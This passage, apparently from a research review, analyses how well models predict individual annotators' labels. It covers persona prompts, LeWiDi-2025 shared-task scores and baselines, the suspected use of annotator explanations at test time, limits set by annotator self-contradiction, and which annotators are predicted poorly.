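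Personas helped most when annotators disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less when one annotator's rating was far from the others. In the election survey, where background predicts many answers well, the best models captured up to 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. So language models can use a description of a person when it is informative, but for most annotation tasks it isn't. Cai and Zafarani tested three other models on two datasets and found that adding demographics to the prompt, without training the models, lowered ROC-AUC in five of six comparisons.

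*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 2 13B to label two datasets from the 2023 competition, giving it personas based on the published descriptions of the annotators. The personas' labels agreed with one another much more than the annotators' labels did. On HS-Brexit, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the six annotators and between 0.58 and 0.81 for their personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the output. On ConvAbuse, it was 0.65 for the annotators and up to 0.91 for the personas.

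The personas also matched the wrong annotators. Seven of the eight ConvAbuse annotators were most similar to a single persona, a white British woman named Olivia, and six of the eight personas matched no annotator. On HS-Brexit, the persona of a male Muslim migrant matched two annotators from the group with a Western background. The instructions may explain part of the mismatch. A sample HS-Brexit prompt asks whether a statement expresses "hate towards Brexit", whereas the human annotators looked for hate speech.

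Sarumi and colleagues then trained annotator models on the generated labels. On the human labels for HS-Brexit, a model with annotator identifiers had an F1 of 77.6, compared with 68.6 for a text-only model. On the labels from the individual personas, the model with identifiers did worse, with an F1 of 69.4 compared with 72.2. The personas' labeling habits were apparently not distinct enough for the identifiers to help. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may play personas better.

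### Estimating a group's view is a different task

Language models can be much better at estimating what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (April 2026), Amin, Tian and colleagues asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the group per comment. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

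This is a lower bar than it may seem, because a few opinions are a small sample. If a share *m* of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of *k* randomly chosen members' yes-or-no labels has an expected squared error of

*m*(1 − *m*)/*k*.

For *m* = 0.7, this is 0.21 for one label and 0.053 for four. An estimate that is typically off by 0.23 is as accurate as four people's labels, because 0.23² is also 0.053.

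Amin and colleagues also asked people to estimate the group's view. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three gender groups, even when the person belonged to the group. But when the researchers separated sensitivity to group differences from general skill at judging toxicity, people still did better in some cases. The researchers also consider people indispensable for small or very specific groups, and for decisions in which the people affected should take part.

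A good estimate for a group can still be a poor prediction for its members. A model that correctly estimates that 70% of women find a comment toxic will predict "toxic" for every woman and be wrong about 30% of them. Amin and colleagues suggest that this difference between estimating groups and predicting individuals may be one reason studies of persona prompts have had mixed results. Predicting individuals requires information about how members of a group differ, which the group's average doesn't contain.

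### Stereotyping and privacy

Predicting the same label for every member of a group amounts to stereotyping, and a good average score can hide it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles brought language models closer to group averages in five of seven cases, but by pulling the answers towards the centre of each group. Someone whose views are unusual for their group may then get a worse prediction than they would without the profile.

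In response to concerns about sorting people into groups, Hu and Collier say they used existing, anonymised datasets with established categories, such as those of the US Census Bureau, and only to study what language models can do. This reasonably defends the research, but it doesn't justify replacing someone's actual opinion with a prediction.

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) gives a stronger reason for using demographics. Members of a group that a post attacks may understand the harm better and have more at stake, so a moderation system may need to give their views more weight. The paper's model has one component for each annotator group and one for each group that a post may target. With ten of each, it needs 20 components, compared with 100 if every pair had its own. The ecological fallacy is less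 of a problem here than in predicting individuals, because the system needs the views of a group.

Gupta and colleagues add that their method is less invasive because it needs only group membership, not details about individuals. That is true of broad groups, but combining several attributes can single out one person, as the unique profiles in the intimacy dataset show. Ignatev and colleagues, whose data also included annotators' backgrounds, write that nobody can use the data to harm individuals because the datasets' creators anonymised it. That claim is too strong for a dataset with as few annotators as VEN.

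Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) conclude that learning from a person's own labels is more promising than using demographics. Learning from labels also avoids assuming that people think like their group, but it requires a record of the person's judgments, which may reveal more about them than their age or gender does.

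## How good are current predictions, and how good could they be?

In LeWiDi-2025, the best system on each dataset had 9% to 78% less error than the most-frequent baseline. The table gives the annotator-level scores that Leonardelli and colleagues published. The metric is NAD for CSC and Par, error rate for MP, and multilabel error rate for VEN, and lower is better for all three.

| System | CSC | MP | Par | VEN | Average rank |
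|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 | 2 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 3.25 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 | 3.75 |
| Most-frequent baseline | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 | 4.75 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 | 5 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.345 | 6.5 |
| LPI-RIT | 0.331 | 0.324 | 0.437 | none | 7.5 |
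| Random baseline | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 | 8.75 |

The table leaves out two entries whose teams did not describe their systems. One of them is probably a second entry from McMaster, because it has the same scores on CSC and MP as McMaster's other entry and is named after the McMaster paper's first author.

The next table divides the winner's improvement on each dataset by the baseline's error.

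| Dataset | Baseline | Best score | Winner | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC (sarcasm) | 0.239 | 0.156 | Opt-ICL | 35% |
| MP (irony) | 0.316 | 0.289 | Opt-ICL | 9% |
| Par (paraphrases) | 0.362 | 0.080 | twinhter | 78% |
| VEN (inference) | 0.345 | 0.124 | twinhter | 64% |

On MP, the winning system, Opt-ICL, correctly predicted roughly 500 more of the 18,693 test labels than the baseline, which ignores the text. It was the only system that beat the baseline significantly. DeMeVa and McMaster did slightly better than the baseline, and the other four systems in the table did worse.

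Opt-ICL removed four times as large a share of the error on CSC as on MP, even though CSC has more annotators (872 compared with 506) and fewer training labels for each of them. This is evidence against Leonardelli and colleagues' suggestion that MP was hard because it has so many annotators. Part of the gain on CSC may come from learning how sarcastic each annotator's assigned author was, which has no equivalent in MP.

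### Ties and missing entries

The organisers ranked the teams on each dataset and averaged the ranks. To find ties, they used the Wilcoxon test to compare the best system with the others in order of score. Every system that did not differ significantly from the leader shared its rank, and the first system that did differ significantly became the leader of the next group.

This procedure can give different ranks to systems with almost equal scores. On MP, DeMeVa led the group tied for second place, which included the most-frequent baseline. The twinhter system scored only 0.003 worse than the baseline but came sixth, because it differed significantly from DeMeVa.

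Ties are also more common on small test sets. On MP, which has 3,756 items, the gap of 0.011 between Opt-ICL and DeMeVa was significant. On VEN, which has only 50, DeMeVa and BoN Appetit tied for second place despite a gap of 0.044.

The organisers gave teams the random baseline's score on any dataset they skipped. One team entered only VEN and tied for second on it, but came ninth overall. The average rank therefore depends on participation as well as accuracy, so scores on single datasets are a better measure of how well a method works.

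### One label for everyone, or one for each annotator?

The organisers' description of the most-frequent baseline suggests that it predicts the same label for every annotator, but Nguyen and Dang, like Ruiz and colleagues, describe it as predicting each annotator's own most common label.

The scores suggest that the official baseline predicts a single label for everybody. Ruiz and colleagues calculated the baseline on the training data and got 0.30 on MP, while the official test score is 0.316. Their score is slightly too good if they chose each annotator's most common label from the same data they tested it on. But this effect should be small, because the average MP annotator has about 120 training labels. It is about 0.04 for an annotator who uses both labels equally often and almost nothing for one with a clear preference. The official baseline therefore seems weaker than theirs.

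The label counts for VEN also make it more likely that the official baseline gave empty answers there, as suggested earlier. Sarumi and colleagues list 61 entailment, 93 neutral and 45 contradiction labels in the test set. Some annotators chose two labels for an item, and some skipped items, so these 199 labels probably come from 190 to 194 answers. Predicting "neutral" every time would then give an error of about 0.356, while answering "no" to all three questions would give between 0.342 and 0.349, which matches the official 0.345. Ruiz and colleagues got 0.33 on the training data, which fits always predicting "neutral" instead, so their baseline apparently differs from the official one.

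This evidence is indirect, and only the organisers' code could settle the question. But the choice of baseline affects how good the systems look. Always predicting each annotator's most common label gave an error of 0.21 on CSC and 0.30 on MP in the training data. Opt-ICL's error was 26% lower than that on CSC but only 4% lower on MP, and DeMeVa was the only other system to beat this baseline on CSC. The comparison is a little unfair to the systems, mainly on CSC, where annotators have about 29 labels each and luck can easily decide which is most common. Even so, the per-annotator baseline is the better test of whether a model has learned more than each person's most common label.

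### Did twinhter read the annotators' explanations?

The most impressive scores in the competition, twinhter's 0.080 on Par and 0.124 on VEN, probably don't measure prediction. Annotators in these two datasets wrote a short explanation for each label, and twinhter seems to have used the explanation as input when it predicted the label.

Nguyen and Dang turned each item into one training example per annotator. For Par, the input is the two questions and the explanation written by the annotator whose rating the model must predict. A small BERT-type model converts this text into a vector, and the system adds the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. VEN works the same way, with the premise and hypothesis in place of the questions.

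An annotator's explanation can reveal a great deal about the label. Sorensen and Choi print several explanations by one Par annotator. For a pair of questions about what new employees should know before their first day at two different firms, the annotator gave a rating of -1 and wrote "The companies are different." Another pair, which asks for the meaning of two different foreign words, also got a -1, with the explanation "The words to be translated are different." For a model that has seen the first explanation and its rating, the second explanation is a good clue to the second rating, even if the model ignores the questions.

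This would be harmless if the system had received explanations only in training, but the competition's test files very likely contained them too. Nguyen and Dang describe a single input format and make no exception for test items. According to Sarumi and colleagues, the test set in the version of VEN that the organisers later released has 199 explanations for its 199 labels. The organisers withheld the test labels during the competition, but the explanations are in a separate field for other information. A system trained on explanations would also be unlikely to win by a wide margin if the test items lacked them. None of these sources states outright that the competition's test files contained explanations.

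An annotator's explanation exists only once the annotator has judged the item, so anyone who has it could usually ask for the label too. Inferring a label from its explanation can still be useful, for instance to find labels that contradict their explanations, but it doesn't predict how an annotator would judge a new item.

Nguyen and Dang's results suggest that their success on Par and VEN came from the annotators' explanations, though they attribute it to the small number of annotators and the rich information about them. On the two datasets without explanations, the same design reduced the baseline's error by 5% (CSC) or not at all (MP). Those two datasets also differ in other ways, above all in having hundreds of annotators, so measuring how much the explanations contributed would require a run on Par and VEN without them, which Nguyen and Dang don't report. Their comparison model without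 annotator information received all the annotators' explanations together, with nothing to show who wrote which. Its worse soft labels (2.04 compared with 0.98 on Par) therefore don't show that the annotators' personal details helped.

They also trained a much simpler model that only looks at which words occur in the text and explanation. It scored 0.24 on VEN, about as well as GPT-4o did without explanations, and 0.34 on Par, hardly better than the baseline. To predict the rating from an explanation, a model therefore has to connect the explanation's meaning with a position on the scale.

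Leonardelli and colleagues note that all three leading systems used explanations and conclude that these help models understand the reasons behind labels. But the prompts in Opt-ICL and DeMeVa contained explanations only for items the annotator had already labelled. Opt-ICL's format also puts the rating before the explanation, so the model has to predict the rating first. Using GPT-4o without any explanations, Ignatev and colleagues still got 0.13 on Par.

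The next table shows the best official scores without twinhter.

| Dataset | Best score | System | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.156 | Opt-ICL | 35% |
| MP | 0.289 | Opt-ICL | 9% |
| Par | 0.119 | Opt-ICL | 67% |
| VEN | 0.228 | DeMeVa | 34% |

Predictions are still most successful on Par, where an error of 0.13 means that GPT-4o, given ten of the annotator's earlier ratings, was off by 1.3 points on average on a scale from -5 to 5. The difference is larger on VEN, where, by the conversion used earlier, twinhter's score corresponds to predicting the right label about 81% of the time and DeMeVa's to about 66%.

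### How often do people contradict themselves?

A better model could lower these errors further, but not to zero. If an annotator would give different answers to the same item on different days, no model can predict every answer correctly.

Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators contradict themselves on about 25% of repeated items. Xu and Jurgens, citing the 2025 version of the study, report that this figure covers four language tasks.

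This does not mean that at least 25% of predictions must be wrong. Suppose someone answers "yes" to an item with probability *q* each time they see it. Two independent answers differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round, which has probability

*d* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The best possible prediction is the more likely answer. It is wrong with probability *e*, the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, so

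*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

If every item is equally uncertain, setting *d* to 0.25 gives

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.25))/2 ≈ 0.146.

In practice, some items are clearer than others, so the average error depends on how the uncertainty is spread across them, as in these examples.

| The annotator's answers | Contradictions | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has an 85% and a 15% answer | 25% | 0.15 |
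| Two thirds of the items have a 75% and a 25% answer, the rest are certain | 25% | 0.17 |
| Half of the items are coin flips, the rest are certain | 25% | 0.25 |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For yes-or-no labels, a contradiction rate of 25% implies an unavoidable average error between about 0.15 and 0.25. The error is lowest when all items are equally uncertain, because a graph of *d* against *e* curves downwards. It can't exceed 0.25, because 2(1 − *e*) is at least 1 and so *e* is never larger than *d*. Having more possible labels barely changes this range. The lower end is 0.14 with three labels and stays above 0.13 with any number.

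The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent and that the person's probabilities stay the same between them, but neither is quite true. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, in which case the true limit is higher. A lasting change of mind can also make the two answers differ without making them unpredictable. If an annotator becomes more lenient halfway through the job, a model that knows when each label was given could predict both answers, so the true limit would be lower. The calculation also assumes that the repeated items are typical of the dataset.

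With these reservations, Opt-ICL's improvement on MP looks larger when it is compared with the improvement that is possible. The baseline's error is 0.316. If 0.25 of that is unavoidable, a perfect model could remove only 0.066, and Opt-ICL's reduction of 0.027 is about two fifths of that. If only 0.15 is unavoidable, Opt-ICL achieves about a sixth of the possible reduction. In either case, a perfect model would still make at least half as many errors as Opt-ICL. But the figure of 0.25 is an average over four tasks, and nobody seems to have measured it for MP.

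### The limit for ratings

Rating scales have a similar limit. Suppose two ratings of the same item by the same person differ by *D* points on average, and the best possible guess, the person's median rating, is off by *M* points on average. Then

*D*/2 ≤ *M* ≤ *D*.

The median's average error, *M*, is at most *D*, because guessing the person's earlier rating already gives an average error of *D*. Two ratings can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the median, so *D* is at most 2*M*. The assumptions are the same as for yes-or-no labels.

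Opt-ICL's predicted ratings on CSC are off by about 0.8 points on average. We can't tell from this score how much of the error is avoidable, because that depends on how much annotators differ from their own earlier ratings. If they differ by 1 point on average, even a perfect model would be off by at least 0.5 points, and future systems could remove at most a little over a third of Opt-ICL's error. If they differ by 0.2 points, a perfect model would be off by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and most of Opt-ICL's error is avoidable.

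### Estimating a ceiling from disagreement between people

A method from August 2026 needs no repeated labels. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates how well any model could predict the label of a randomly chosen annotator. If a share *p*(*y*) of the annotator population would choose label *y* for an item, the lowest possible error on it is

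1 − max *p*(*y*).

Inoshita's limit resembles the annotator-blind floor described earlier, but it is based on everyone who might have labelled the item, not only the people who did.

The difference matters because few annotators label each item. Suppose 70% of people would call a reply ironic, so the true limit is 0.30. Three random annotators all agree 37% of the time, which makes the item look perfectly predictable. The other 63% of the time they split two to one, which makes the limit look like 0.33. The average estimate is 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21, well below the true value.

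Inoshita therefore calculates a range of estimates. The lowest uses the raw shares, and the highest corrects for the tendency of small samples to look too unanimous. Another estimate, usually between these two, adjusts each item's shares based on which patterns of agreement are common in the whole dataset.

The method also splits each item's annotators into two groups, then estimates the limit from one group and scores a classifier on the other. If both used the same labels, the same chance errors would affect both. Finally, it tries to remove careless answers by assuming that annotator *j* gives a random label with some probability *ε*(*j*) and a genuine one otherwise. Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the most cautious combination of these choices.

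On GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments labelled for emotions, a typical classifier had an error of 0.388 over seven categories. Estimates of the lowest possible error ran from 0.258 to 0.391 before careless answers were removed. If the lowest estimate is right, a third of the classifier's error is avoidable. The highest estimate must be too high, because the classifier's error is already below it. Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The only conclusion that passed Inoshita's test was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

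The results for irony are more relevant to MP. On EPIC, the English irony dataset, the estimated limit was between 0.21 and 0.26, or 0.14 after careless answers were removed. Opt-ICL's 0.289 on MP is above this range, even though Opt-ICL uses the annotators' past labels and the limit applies to models that don't. If MP resembles EPIC, even the best system could improve considerably just by judging the texts better. The comparison is rough because MP includes eight languages that EPIC lacks.

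A model that knows who the annotator is can have a lower error than Inoshita's limit, and its own limit can't be higher because it could always ignore the annotator's identity. The difference between Inoshita's upper figure of 0.26 for irony and the lower figure of 0.15 from the contradiction rate suggests that knowing the annotator can reduce the error by at most about 0.11 on such data. The two figures come from different studies, and the true reduction could be much smaller.

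The step that removes careless answers is also a poor fit for perspectivist data, because it assumes that everyone's genuine answers to an item follow the same distribution. An annotator with unusual but stable opinions would often deviate from this distribution, so the method would probably treat many of that person's answers as noise. It estimated an average noise rate of 26% for irony, and some of that could be the differences between people that a perspectivist model is supposed to learn.

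### Do annotators have an opinion to predict?

People may contradict themselves because they never had a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make this argument in *Position* (April 2026) about the preference ratings that developers use to train language models. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

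In PRISM, people rated responses from language models. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). A second analysis covered 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical.

| Suspected reason for the difference | Cases | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 |
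| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 |

One annotator saw a model answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think that such an exchange gives people nothing to have an opinion about. The same may be true for a CSC annotator who has to rate how sarcastic "hi" is. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. One could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

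The 44 cases show what kinds of contradiction occur but not how often, because the researchers selected them for having a large gap. The assigned reasons are interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the annotators why they contradicted themselves. The overall figures for PRISM are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average gap of 23.7 points for all 683 pairs. If 80% of the pairs are less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to average almost 60 points apart, well above the 35 points in the 44 identical cases. The 20% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

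In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words, and annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded version.

An annotator's inconsistency limits how well a model can predict their labels only when they give different answers to exactly the same item. If they reliably react to words such as "override" and "alarms", a model that reads the prompt can learn this habit, even though the resulting labels may be a bad measure of the person's values.

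Ghafouri and colleagues found that even annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent, so filtering out careless annotators would not eliminate inconsistency. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. If so, nobody can infer from a profile how predictable a person is, and the only way to find out is to show that person some items twice.

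### Which datasets have repeated labels?

None of the four LeWiDi-2025 datasets allows a direct estimate of the limit.

| Dataset | Same person, same item, labelled again? |
|---|---|
| CSC, MP, Par | No |
| VEN | No, but the annotators later reviewed their own labels and explanations |
| PluriHarms | No, only similar or reworded prompts |
| PRISM | Yes, for some exchanges |

VEN's second round is not a substitute for having people label the same items again, because someone can accept an old explanation and still choose a different label the second time. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the most widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person. BRIGHTER, one of the emotion datasets in Inoshita's study, has no annotator identifiers, so researchers couldn't match a person's answers even if that person had labelled an item twice.

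Collecting the missing labels would not take much work. If the contradiction rate is near 25%, 300 repeated answers would measure it to within about 5 percentage points. For Par, each of the four annotators would re-rate 75 items, ideally after a long enough break to forget their first ratings.

For yes-or-no labels, even an exact contradiction rate wouldn't narrow the range of 0.15 to 0.25. A third answer to the same item doesn't help, because the chance that three answers split two to one is always 1.5 times the contradiction rate. A fourth answer does help, because about 9% of items should split two to two if every item is slightly uncertain, as in the first row of the table of contradictions, but about 19% should if half of the items are coin flips.

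## Which annotators are predicted badly, and does the score show it?

A single score for a whole dataset can hide large differences in how well a model predicts each annotator, and how much it hides depends on whether errors are averaged within each item first. Suppose a dataset has two items, and the model is wrong about both annotators of the first and right about all 20 annotators of the second. Averaging the two items' error rates gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while pooling the 22 labels gives 2/22 ≈ 0.09.

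One can also average the annotators' individual error rates. If the two people who labelled the first item are among the 20 who labelled the second, each has an error rate of 0.5 and the other 18 have 0, so the average is 0.05. If those two labelled only the first item, the average is 0.09 again.

| Average over | Weight of one label | Labels that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1 / (items × annotators of that item) | Those on items with few annotators |
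| Labels (pooled) | 1 / all labels | None, so people with many labels dominate |
| Annotators | 1 / (annotators × labels by that person) | Those of people with few labels |

LeWiDi-2025 averages over items rather than annotators. This makes no difference for Par, because the same four people rated every item. In MP, a person's influence on the score depends partly on how many others rated the same items, which isn't a good reason to give anyone more weight.

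Pooling all labels into one error rate can hide failures for most of the people in a dataset. Suppose one annotator supplies 910 yes-or-no labels and nine others supply 10 each, and a model is wrong about 10% of the first person's labels and 50% of everyone else's. The pooled error is (91 + 45)/1,000 = 0.136, although the model does no better than chance for nine of the ten people. Averaging the ten annotators' error rates gives 0.46.

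A developer can use the pooled error to estimate how many predictions will be wrong, and the average by annotator to estimate how well the model works for a typical person. The average by annotator is noisier, because one mistake changes the error rate by 0.25 for someone with four test labels.

### Why F1 is lower when calculated by annotator

Ignatev and colleagues report macro F1 both pooled over all labels and averaged over annotators. The two scores can differ widely even if everyone labels the same number of texts.

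Suppose Ann calls eight of ten texts ironic and Bea calls two of ten ironic, and a model always predicts "ironic" for Ann and "not ironic" for Bea. It gets 16 of the 20 labels right, and its pooled macro F1 is 0.80. But Ann's F1 is 0.89 for "ironic" and 0 for "not ironic", an average of 0.44. Bea's average is also 0.44, with the two class scores swapped. Predicting each person's usual answer is enough for a high pooled score here. It adds little to the annotator-level score, which depends mostly on whether the model can predict which texts each person finds ironic.

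This probably explains why the generated adapters scored 65.1 on the pooled labels of EPIC but 53.2 for the average annotator, even though the annotators labelled similar numbers of texts. The gap was much smaller for the majority-label classifier, which can't learn anyone's usual answer. So an annotator-level score much lower than the pooled one doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts badly for annotators with few labels.

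### Annotators who disagree with the others

In the largest study of which annotators are predicted badly, published in October 2026, Lowmanstone and colleagues ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or ratings. They tested whether the prediction error was higher for annotators who disagreed more with others or who labelled fewer texts.

The algorithms were three simple averages, two methods from recommender systems, five versions of the design with separate output layers, two versions of a related design with a small network for each annotator, and three versions of TabFM, a pre-trained model that fills gaps in tables. About 5% of each dataset's labels were used for testing. Every text and every annotator kept at least one label in the training data, so an algorithm could often use other people's labels for the same text. In LeWiDi-2025, by contrast, the test texts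 do not appear in the training data.

An annotator's disagreement score is the share of other annotators who gave a different answer to the same text, averaged over the texts. On the "hi" item, two of the three others differed from A812, for a score of 2/3, and all three differed from A813, for a score of 1. Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the person did not label. The regression is

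*Y*(*m*, *d*, *j*) = *α*(*m*, *d*) + *β*₁*D*(*d*, *j*) + *β*₂*S*(*d*, *j*) + *γC*(*d*, *j*) + *ε*,

where *Y* is the normalised squared error of algorithm *m* for annotator *j* in dataset *d*. The term *α* absorbs how well each algorithm does on each dataset overall, so the regression only compares people within a dataset. *D* and *S* are disagreement and sparsity, and *C* is the logarithm of one plus the number of the person's test labels. All three are in standard deviations. Annotators with more test labels count for more, because their error estimates are more reliable.

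| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% interval | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | 0.00000004 |
| Fewer texts labelled | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.16 |

For an algorithm that outputs yes or no, 0.025 means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, a typical miss grows from 30 points to about 34 (√(0.09 + 0.025) ≈ 0.34).

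Of the 46 datasets, 27 come from only three collections, in which the same people rated the same texts for several qualities, such as joy and fear. Lowmanstone and colleagues therefore grouped the datasets into 16 families and repeated the regression on 10,000 random resamples of the families. The effect of disagreement varied in size but remained. Leaving out any one of the six families of algorithms didn't change the results much. This second check matters because one of the simple averages predicts a person's rating from other people's ratings of the same text, so it is bound to do badly on people who disagree with the others.

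### Does it matter how many texts someone labels?

Lowmanstone and colleagues infer that predictions are unlikely to be much worse for people who withhold their ratings, though they add that a correlational study can't confirm this. The inference is weak for people with very few labels.

Sparsity gives every extra label equal weight. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 changes sparsity 40 times as much as going from 5 to 30. But a model probably learns more about a person from the first 30 labels than from the second thousand, as in the formula for partial pooling, where the benefit of further labels soon levels off.

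The regression also has little data on people with few labels. With a 5% test set, someone with 20 labels has about one test label, and someone with a single label can't have any. Lowmanstone and colleagues included *C* because their data split ties the number of test labels to the number of training labels. But *C* also measures how much a person labelled, so it may absorb part of the effect they were looking for. They don't report *γ*.

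### Why a dissenter can be hard to predict

The result for disagreement is much stronger. Lowmanstone and colleagues describe it as a bias of existing algorithms towards people with popular opinions, but it could also arise without such a bias. Suppose all other annotators agree about every post, and 30% of the posts are about religion.

| Annotator | Disagrees with the others | Lowest possible error |
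|---|---|---|
| Ann slips at random on one post in ten | 10% | 10% |
| Bea gives the opposite answer on every post about religion | 30% | 0% |
| Cem answers at random | 50% | 50% |

A model that predicts the shared answer for everyone has an error of 30% for Bea, and a better model could avoid all of it. The same model has an error of 50% for Cem, which no model could reduce. Both errors raise the coefficient *β*₁, so researchers can't use it to tell how much of the extra error comes from ignoring people like Bea. They would have to compare each person's error with that person's self-consistency.

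The regression adds to the problem by leaving out the difficulty of the texts, so an annotator who happened to get ambiguous ones will disagree with others more and also be harder to predict. It also counts any difference in ratings as complete disagreement, even 50 versus 51 out of 100 for the same headline. An annotator who favors the ends of the scale will seldom match others exactly and will also have larger squared errors.

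Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase annotator agreement. Such guidelines would probably lower the prediction error, but partly by changing the labels to be predicted, as the detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

### Inconsistent answers to hard items

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, February 2026) looks more closely at the people a model fails to predict. Its annotators decided how two neighbouring sentences relate when no word such as "because" or "but" connects them. In one example, a man lowers a car window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain. One annotator read this as a contrast (he opened the window although it was raining), while another read the two events as simultaneous.

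The dataset has labels from 164 crowd workers, about ten per item. Yung and colleagues tested all models with a coarse set of 5 relations and a fine set of 17. The table shows the share of individual labels predicted correctly.

| Model | 5 relations | 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Trained on soft labels | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Separate output layers | 0.34 | 0.10 |
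| Annotator embeddings | 0.84 | 0.44 |

In Yung and colleagues' experiments, annotator embeddings were the best method for predicting individual annotators with both sets of relations. Their error was 70% lower than the soft-label model's with 5 relations and 21% lower with 17. Separate output layers did worse than the models that ignore annotators. Yung and colleagues' conclusion that existing annotator-specific models perform poorly unless the ambiguity is reduced is therefore true of separate output layers. It also fits soft-label prediction better than it fits the embedding results, because with 17 relations, pooling the embedding model's predictions gave a worse soft label than predicting it directly.

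They then grouped the annotators by how many labels each had in the training data and, separately, by how closely each person's labels matched the majority's.

| Annotators | 5 relations | 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer labels (93 on average) | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| More labels (540 on average) | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Low agreement with the majority | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Medium agreement | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| High agreement | 0.85 | 0.44 |

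Both results match those of Lowmanstone and colleagues. The number of labels per annotator made no clear difference, although even the group with fewer labels had 93 each, about three times as many as the average CSC annotator. Agreement did make a difference, and with 17 relations the model correctly predicted only a quarter of the labels from the annotators who agreed least.

One annotator had an unusual preference for comparisons and another for causes and conditions, and the model predicted well when each would choose these labels. It did worse with two others who often answered that the sentences had no direct relation. Yung and colleagues read these cases and found that the two annotators tended to answer "no relation" when an item was difficult. They interpret this as a fallback under uncertainty rather than a consistent preference.

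Such a fallback may still be predictable. If someone always answers "no relation" to hard items, a model could learn the habit, provided it can identify which items that person finds hard. Nobody labelled the same item twice, so the study can't show whether these annotators would have repeated their answers.

Yung and colleagues also examined 300 labels that three annotators gave to the same 100 items. They found that 35% of the labels matched the label from at least one of the other two annotators for that item.

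| Reason for a label that matched neither of the others | Share of all 300 |
|---|---|
| The text allows several readings | 31% |
| An annotation error | 11% |
| Complex sentences | 10% |
| The connecting words on offer did not fit | 8% |
| Subtle cues that some annotators missed | 5% |

The first group includes the personal preferences that an annotator-aware model is supposed to learn. The other reasons account for 34% of the labels, and many of those probably depend on momentary attention or the wording of a particular item. The categories are the researchers' own judgments, and they acknowledge that the line between an error and an unusual reading may be blurred in this task.

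### Does a model reproduce who agrees with whom?

An error rate counts wrong labels but doesn't show whether a model has captured the pattern of agreement among annotators. The simplest measure of this is the item-level disagreement correlation. For nominal labels, the disagreement on an item equals its annotator-blind floor. Ignatev and colleagues calculate it from the true labels and from the predicted ones, correlate the two across items, and report the result alongside F1. A model with a high correlation predicts more disagreement where there is more, but it can still be wrong about which annotators disagree, which is how the adapters could beat AART on this measure on EPIC while scoring lower on F1.

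Relational measures compare annotators with one another. Xu and Jurgens mention two that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. DIC tests whether a model preserves the structure of agreement between annotators. BAE (Behavior Alignment Explainability) tests whether explanations of the model's predictions fit the real pattern of agreement.

In a simple version of the idea, you calculate how often each pair of annotators' true labels agree and how often their predicted labels agree, then average the absolute difference over all pairs. Suppose Ann and Bea both label four items 1, 1, 0, 0 and Cem labels them 0, 1, 1, 0. Ann and Bea agree on all four items, and each agrees with Cem on two.

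| Prediction | Error rate | Disagreement correlation | Average gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority label for everyone | 0.17 | undefined | 0.33 |
| Bea's and Cem's labels swapped | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Every label reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

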